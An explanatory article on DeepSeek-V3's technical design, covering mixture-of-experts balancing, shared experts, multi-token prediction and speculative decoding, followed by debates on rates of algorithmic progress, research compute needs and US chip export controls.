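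Balanced token counts don't guarantee that the experts are useful. Li, Jin and colleagues, who studied 50-billion-parameter models with 512 experts, argue that experts can fail in at least two ways and that the usual load statistics detect only one of them, in which a few experts take most of the tokens. Engineers who trained a 60-billion-parameter model with 768 experts per layer and DeepSeek's bias rule found another kind of failure, in which the weights of experts in the lower layers shrank toward zero while the loss and the load statistics looked normal. Switching off all the routed experts in those layers barely changed the model's quality. The engineers traced the shrinkage partly to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, which kept reducing them by a fixed proportion while the training signal was too weak to build them up again.

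### Should some experts be exempt from balancing?

The balancing rule doesn't apply to V3's shared expert, which processes every token. According to recodechinaai, in *DeepSeek's Next Move*, the company's first mixture-of-experts design had 2 shared experts and chose 6 of 64 routed experts for each token. V2 also had 2 shared experts and chose 6 of 160, and V3 has 1 and chooses 8 of 256.

*1 bookmark for 2025-01-30* summarizes Erdil's case for this arrangement, which is that the model can store common information efficiently without spreading it evenly over all the experts. Balanced routing sends each of the 256 experts about 1/32 of the tokens. Nearly every token needs some knowledge of basic grammar, so if only routed experts held that knowledge, at least 32 of them would each need a copy. A shared expert can hold a single copy instead, while one or two routed experts can handle the few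 tokens that need knowledge of, say, maritime law.

DeepSeek tested shared experts in 2024 on a model with about 2 billion parameters. Switching off the shared expert and using one more routed expert instead raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414. This shows that the shared expert had learned things the others had not. It doesn't show that having a shared expert improved the model, because a model trained without one would have learned to store that knowledge elsewhere. DeepSeek also trained versions with 1, 2 and 4 shared experts, and their losses were almost identical (1.808, 1.806 and 1.811).

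A fairer test is to train two models from the start, one with a shared expert and one without. The Allen Institute for AI did this in 2024 for its open model OLMoE, and the version with a shared expert did slightly worse. The institute's researchers reasoned that always using one expert leaves the router fewer combinations to choose from.

Qwen3 dropped the shared expert that an earlier Qwen model had used. Junyang Lin, one of its developers, told Raschka that the team hadn't seen a big enough improvement from the shared expert and worried that it would make inference harder to optimize. OpenAI's gpt-oss models don't have one either. But Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 do, and Alibaba brought the shared expert back in Qwen3-Next a few months after Qwen3.

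Erdil's reasoning may be sound even though the benefit is hard to measure. Studies of which experts a model uses have repeatedly found a small group of routed experts that handle much of the text on every subject. Models without a shared expert may therefore develop something similar if the load balancing is loose enough. Every model also has parts that process all tokens, including the attention layers, and these can store common knowledge too.

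### Predicting the token after next

At each position in the training text, V3 predicts the next two tokens. The main model predicts the first as usual, and an extra module predicts the second. The module combines the main model's final representation with the embedding (the initial list of numbers) of the actual next token, then passes the result through one more Transformer layer. Both predictions use the same output layer.

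The loss for the second prediction counts for less:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × second-token loss

DeepSeek set this λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest. Errors in the second prediction also change the main model's weights, because the module works from the main model's representation. Training therefore encourages the main model to keep information that is useful further ahead. For example, anticipating the whole phrase "on the other hand" helps the model predict its end from "on the".

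Meta researchers had tried a related method in 2024, in which several output heads independently predict different future tokens. DeepSeek's module takes the intermediate token as input, so it only has to predict one step ahead.

DeepSeek tested MTP at the same two model sizes it used for the balancing rule, but this time trained the larger model on 540 billion tokens. DeepSeek removed the extra module before testing, so the models compared took the same compute to run.

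| | Small, without MTP | Small, with MTP | Large, without MTP | Large, with MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| BBH | 39.0 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| HumanEval | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |

Apart from HumanEval, the gains were smaller in the larger model, and its MMLU score fell. MTP hardly changed how well the models predicted the next token in ordinary text. On a standard collection of test documents, the small model scored 0.729 bits per byte with and without MTP, and the large one improved from 0.658 to 0.657. If MTP helps, it helps mostly on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where the model has to produce a correct sequence of many tokens.

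The MTP models in the comparison also used somewhat more training compute. In V3, the extra layer and the second use of the output layer involve about 1.6 billion weights per token, about 4% of the model's active parameters. The extra compute could explain part of the improvement, but 4% more would not normally raise a GSM8K score from 25 to 31.

### Drafting tokens with the extra module

DeepSeek can discard the module after training or use it for speculative decoding. When the full model produces a token, the module drafts the next one. The full model then processes both tokens in a single pass, which checks the draft. If the full model accepts the draft, the pass yields two new tokens: the draft and the full model's own prediction for the token after it. If it rejects the draft, it substitutes its own choice, and the pass yields one. With the standard rule for accepting drafts, the text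 has the same statistical distribution as it would without drafting.

If the model accepts a draft with probability p, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 2 = 1 + p.

DeepSeek measured an acceptance rate of 85% to 90% across different kinds of text, which gives 1.85 to 1.90 tokens per pass. It reported that generation became 1.8 times as fast. *1 bookmark for 2025-01-30* describes the gain in Erdil's article as a near doubling of inference speed.

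Such a speedup requires that checking two tokens takes hardly longer than processing one. This is roughly true of a dense model with few users, because the chip reads all the weights from memory in either case. In a mixture of experts, the second token usually needs different experts. In his follow-up for Epoch AI, Erdil estimates that each routed expert processes around 1/32 of the tokens. Two tokens with unrelated routing therefore share an expert only occasionally, and together they need 15.75 experts per layer on average, compared with 8 for one token.

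The next table shows the estimated effect for V3. The estimate assumes that routing is random, reading weights accounts for all the running time, drafting takes no time, and the model accepts 87.5% of drafts.

| Conversations at once | Weights read per pass, without drafts | Weights read per pass, with drafts | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 billion | 57 billion | 1.22 |
| 8 | 163 billion | 277 billion | 1.10 |
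| 32 | 434 billion | 585 billion | 1.39 |
| 128 | 659 billion | 670 billion | 1.84 |

With 128 conversations, the tokens already need nearly all the experts, so the drafts add almost nothing to the expert weights that must be read. Someone running V3 alone on a private machine gains much less. The real gain for small numbers of users is probably somewhat higher than the table shows, since neighboring tokens are often about the same subject and may share more experts than they would under random routing.

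At still higher loads, arithmetic becomes the limit, and rejected drafts waste operations that could have served other users. DeepSeek's later drafting system, DSpark, therefore estimates the chance that the main model will accept each drafted token. *DeepSeek's DSpark Gains Velocity* explains that the system checks more drafted tokens when the servers are lightly loaded and fewer when they are busy.

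### Should every token get the same amount of computation?

V3's router selects which experts a token uses but not how many. A token that completes a familiar name goes through eight routed experts in each layer, the same number as one that answers a hard calculation. Using less compute on easy tokens would leave more for difficult ones, so varying the number of experts is a natural place to look for further efficiency gains.

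Google DeepMind researchers had already tried a version of this in 2024, called Mixture-of-Depths. In some layers, a router scores the tokens and sends only a fixed fraction, those with the highest scores, through the layer. The rest skip it. The models matched ordinary Transformers trained with the same compute while using fewer operations per token. But whether a token is among the highest-scoring depends on later tokens, which don't exist yet when the model is generating text, so the researchers had to train the model to predict the outcome from the current token alone.

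LongCat-Flash, which the Chinese company Meituan released in 2025, avoids this problem by building on the mixture of experts. Each expert layer has 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged. The router picks 12 experts for each token, and the more zero-computation experts it picks, the less arithmetic the token needs. The model has 560 billion parameters and uses between 18.6 billion and 31.3 billion of them per token, or about 27 billion on average.

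LongCat-Flash controls that average with a version of DeepSeek's bias rule. If tokens use more than about eight ordinary experts on average, the biases of those experts fall, and the router picks zero-computation experts more often. In Meituan's test on smaller models, this design had a consistently lower loss than one that always used eight ordinary experts, with the same average computation. Uneven allocation therefore helped, though the lower loss doesn't show whether the extra experts went to the tokens that were hardest to predict.

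Few developers have so far varied the number of experts used per token. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 both use eight routed experts for every token, as V3 does. Reasoning models such as R1 instead vary the computation they use by generating more tokens before answering a hard question, which requires no change to the architecture.

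## What did DeepSeek-V3 show about algorithmic progress and the AI race?

V3 outperformed Llama 3 70B, which had taken about twice as much compute to train. In the follow-up for Epoch AI, Erdil attributed this lead to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let a model reach the same capability with less compute. The differences in architecture are public, but DeepSeek hasn't released its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lead came from better data.

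Erdil compared V3's base model with models from labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and still guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in software efficiency. A company six months behind needs 1.7 times as much compute for the same result if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and 3.2 times as much if it falls tenfold. V3 could therefore be much more efficient than Meta's models but somewhat less efficient than the best American ones. The six-month estimate was rough because the leading American labs hadn't published their training compute.

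### Did V3 break the trend?

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Erdil and others, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023. In early 2025 an Epoch AI essay on compute spending cited it to argue that V3's efficiency was not highly unusual. But only five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, V3 matched it with an eleventh of the compute. The table shows how long an elevenfold saving would take at the threefold rate and at three higher rates from newer estimates.

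| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for an elevenfold saving | Saving after five months |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.2 years | 1.6× |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.1× |
| 16× | 10 months | 3.2× |
| 60× | 7 months | 5.5× |

Even the fastest of these rates is too slow. Elevenfold in five months would be more than 300× a year.

The likely explanation is that Llama 3.1 405B is a weak baseline. Meta built it as a standard dense Transformer, although mixtures of experts were already well known. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) cites Google's Switch Transformer, an earlier mixture of experts that trained about seven times as fast as a dense model using the same number of operations per token. DeepSeek had published its mixture-of-experts design in January 2024 and latent attention in May, both before Llama 3.1 came out in July. So most of the ideas behind V3 predate Llama 3.1,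 even though V3 was released five months after it.

It is uncertain how much of the elevenfold gap comes from using experts. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from mixtures of experts at 7 to 11 times, but the upper figure is the ratio between V3 and Llama, which also reflects every other difference between the two models. They also mention an earlier 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that matched the dense LLaMA 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, suggests a factor of two, or perhaps three for V3's highly optimized version. That would leave a factor of about four to six for data, multi-token prediction and anything else Meta did less efficiently.

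Compared with Llama 3 70B, V3 is closer to the trend. Meta released Llama 3 70B eight months before V3. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, it should fall by a factor of 2.1 in eight months. V3 used about half as much compute as Llama 3 70B, in line with the trend, but it was also clearly better. V3 was therefore ahead of the trend, though by much less than the comparison with the 405B model suggests.

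### What the estimates measure

The newer estimates disagree widely, partly because they measure different things.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year and k was 0.168, so the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of about exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

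The weak point is k, because estimating it requires models of different sizes that share the same methods and data, and Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three such families, all Llamas. The LLaMA 2 family gives a rate of 4× a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. Extra compute raised capability less in the LLaMA 3.1 family, so the calculation attributes more of the progress across all models to better methods. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why this family differed and were more suspicious of its result.

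In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimated how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after a model first reaches it. For a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the first model to reach each score and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell by a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×.

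This method can mistake differences between companies for progress over time. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one score level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Scher noted that nobody had made a tenfold improvement in that week. Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B has the same problem.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B skewed Scher's results because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. When Scher left both models out, the median was still 16× and the average was 44×. Shah accepted that the objection was wrong and agreed that 3× is too low for this kind of catching up, but still thought the method unreliable because its results ranged from about 1.2× to over 19,000× at different score levels.

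Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can train on an existing model's outputs, a technique known as distillation, and Scher's figures don't count the compute that went into that model. One of Scher's checks compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and took about a tenth of the compute, but it was a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters, while the older one was dense with 72 billion. As with V3 and Llama, much of the saving may come from a single switch to a sparse design.

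*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the case against rapid, steady gains. Its author, who admits to having no experience of training language models, estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since the Transformer add up to perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, the post uses nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and nanochat cost $73, some 600 times less. The author suggests this breakdown:

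600 ≈ 6 (cheaper hardware) × 8 (better data) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (code tuned to the hardware)

Excluding hardware leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9× a year. So even on this skeptical account, costs nearly halve each year, provided that better data and engineering count as progress.

An Epoch AI essay on software progress, whose author had worked on some of these estimates, gives a best guess that efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. But the author finds it hard to believe that new algorithms alone account for a gain that large. V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so 10× a year would make it about a million times as efficient, and the two models' architectures don't differ nearly enough to explain that. The author thinks better data explains much of the gain.

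Another possible explanation is that some old inventions help more as models grow. According to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, such inventions account for most of the efficiency gains in pre-training over the past decade. In one experiment, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000. If so, the field can seem to improve every year just because companies train larger Transformers. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the figures beyond that are extrapolated.

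If that explanation is right, compute and algorithms aren't separate sources of progress, and a company short of chips would also benefit less from good ideas.

### Does it take a lot of compute to find such ideas?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a full model to test them.

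Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. They could have developed about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

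But the half that a strict cap would rule out includes most of what distinguished V3. The table compares Barnett's figures with the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train V3.

| Innovation | FLOP used in its experiments | Share of V3's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing with a bias | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3.6% |
| Latent attention | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4.7% |
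| Multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's version | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.3% |
| Multi-token prediction, Meta's earlier version | 3.9 × 10²³ | 12% |

At the speed of V3's training run, DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs could have done the latent attention experiments in under three days, while eight GPUs would have taken almost two years. Export controls left DeepSeek with ample compute for such experiments, but a cap of eight GPUs would have forced it to rely on much smaller experiments.

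Barnett counted only the compute used in published experiments, which leaves out failed ideas and most later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed experiments that needed less compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year.

Sanderson and colleagues asked a related question, which is whether an innovation helps at every scale or only in large models. They trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one technique at a time, and measured how much less compute each version needed to reach the loss of an unmodified model:

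| | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

They classify the techniques in the first three rows as compute-independent and those in the last two as compute-dependent, because the last two hurt the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one. The results only partly support this division. The combined gain from the techniques they call compute-independent fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. The larger model with sparse attention also ended with a lower loss than the unmodified one (3.418 versus 3.542), which doesn't fit a gain below 1. They didn't test a mixture of experts, the technique that matters most for V3, so its classification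 as compute-dependent rests on other people's results.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that demonstrating the value of the biggest algorithmic advances has taken a lot of compute, which favors companies with many chips. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson, one of the researchers, replied that leading labs' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. DeepSeek's experiments fit that description, using a few percent of its final run's compute but far more than most universities could afford.

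### Did V3 show that chip controls had failed?

On January 29, 2025, nine days after the release of R1, the think tank Brookings argued in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* that the controls had at least partly backfired. It said they may have sped up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing resources more efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers did work hard to reduce traffic between chips, but much of that work made up for the H800's slower links, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek would have built a worse model with better chips. According to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek's chief executive complained in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

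V3 is also a poor test of strict export controls, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. V3 shows that a company with thousands of slightly weakened GPUs can come close to the frontier, but not how well a company without such GPUs would do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls "even more existentially important", according to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) describes V3 as an expected point on a curve of falling costs and "not a unique breakthrough". Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his judgment that V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

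Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was cutting the compute needed about fourfold a year. That is a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over 7 to 10 months, so V3 would fit the trend if the older American models had taken two to three times its compute. Outsiders couldn't check whether they had, and Amodei had an interest in the answer because he headed a competitor and was already campaigning for tighter controls. Still, Erdil, who had praised DeepSeek's engineering, reached a similar estimate of six months.

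*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the fourfold rate, suggesting that it may involve double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilization falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, the company could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But anyone who had already counted the extra chips at 60% utilization would be counting the same gain twice.

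### Does efficiency reduce the need for chips?

The Epoch AI essay on compute spending argues that more efficient training will lead companies to buy more GPUs, though many commentators expected them to buy fewer. Efficiency makes a large training run more worthwhile because the same money buys a better model. Cheaper AI services also attract more customers, especially where AI can replace other inputs such as human labor. The essay predicts that latent attention and V3's load balancing will work at the largest scales too, so companies with the most chips can use them to build stronger models.

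Supporters of this view often cite the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Erdil considers the analogy weak, because in modern energy markets efficiency usually lowers consumption. The history of AI is better evidence, since spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This contradicts the claim that efficiency must reduce spending, though it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase.

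The same essay also gives the best counterexample, which is US spending on computers. It rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 as computers became cheaper, then fell as a share of GDP even though prices kept falling, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. Spending on AI could follow the same pattern if AI stopped gaining abilities that people would pay for. The author expects AI to keep gaining them and eventually to automate much of human work.

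### Could DeepSeek and its peers keep up?

More than a year after V3, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined whether efficiency could make up for a shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but the best Chinese models and the best open-weight models, many of which are also Chinese, had stayed a roughly constant distance behind the frontier. Chinese labs hadn't fallen far behind or overtaken American labs through efficiency, an outcome neither side of the 2025 debate had quite predicted.

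Erdil argues that efficiency gains rarely stay with one company. If two labs adopt the same improvement, a tenfold difference in their compute remains tenfold. DeepSeek published V3's methods, so its competitors could use them too. Labs with more compute can also test more new ideas and pay higher salaries. Erdil estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

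Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is the main exception because it helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The essay's rough guess is that distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Distillation works less well for small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

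This supports the case for export controls more than the claim that V3 had made them pointless, but it doesn't show how much the controls achieved. Chinese companies could still smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and the essay's author guessed the overall compute gap had not changed much. The author thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and might grow, because American companies were building far larger data centers while China was behind in making its own chips. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, had said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".
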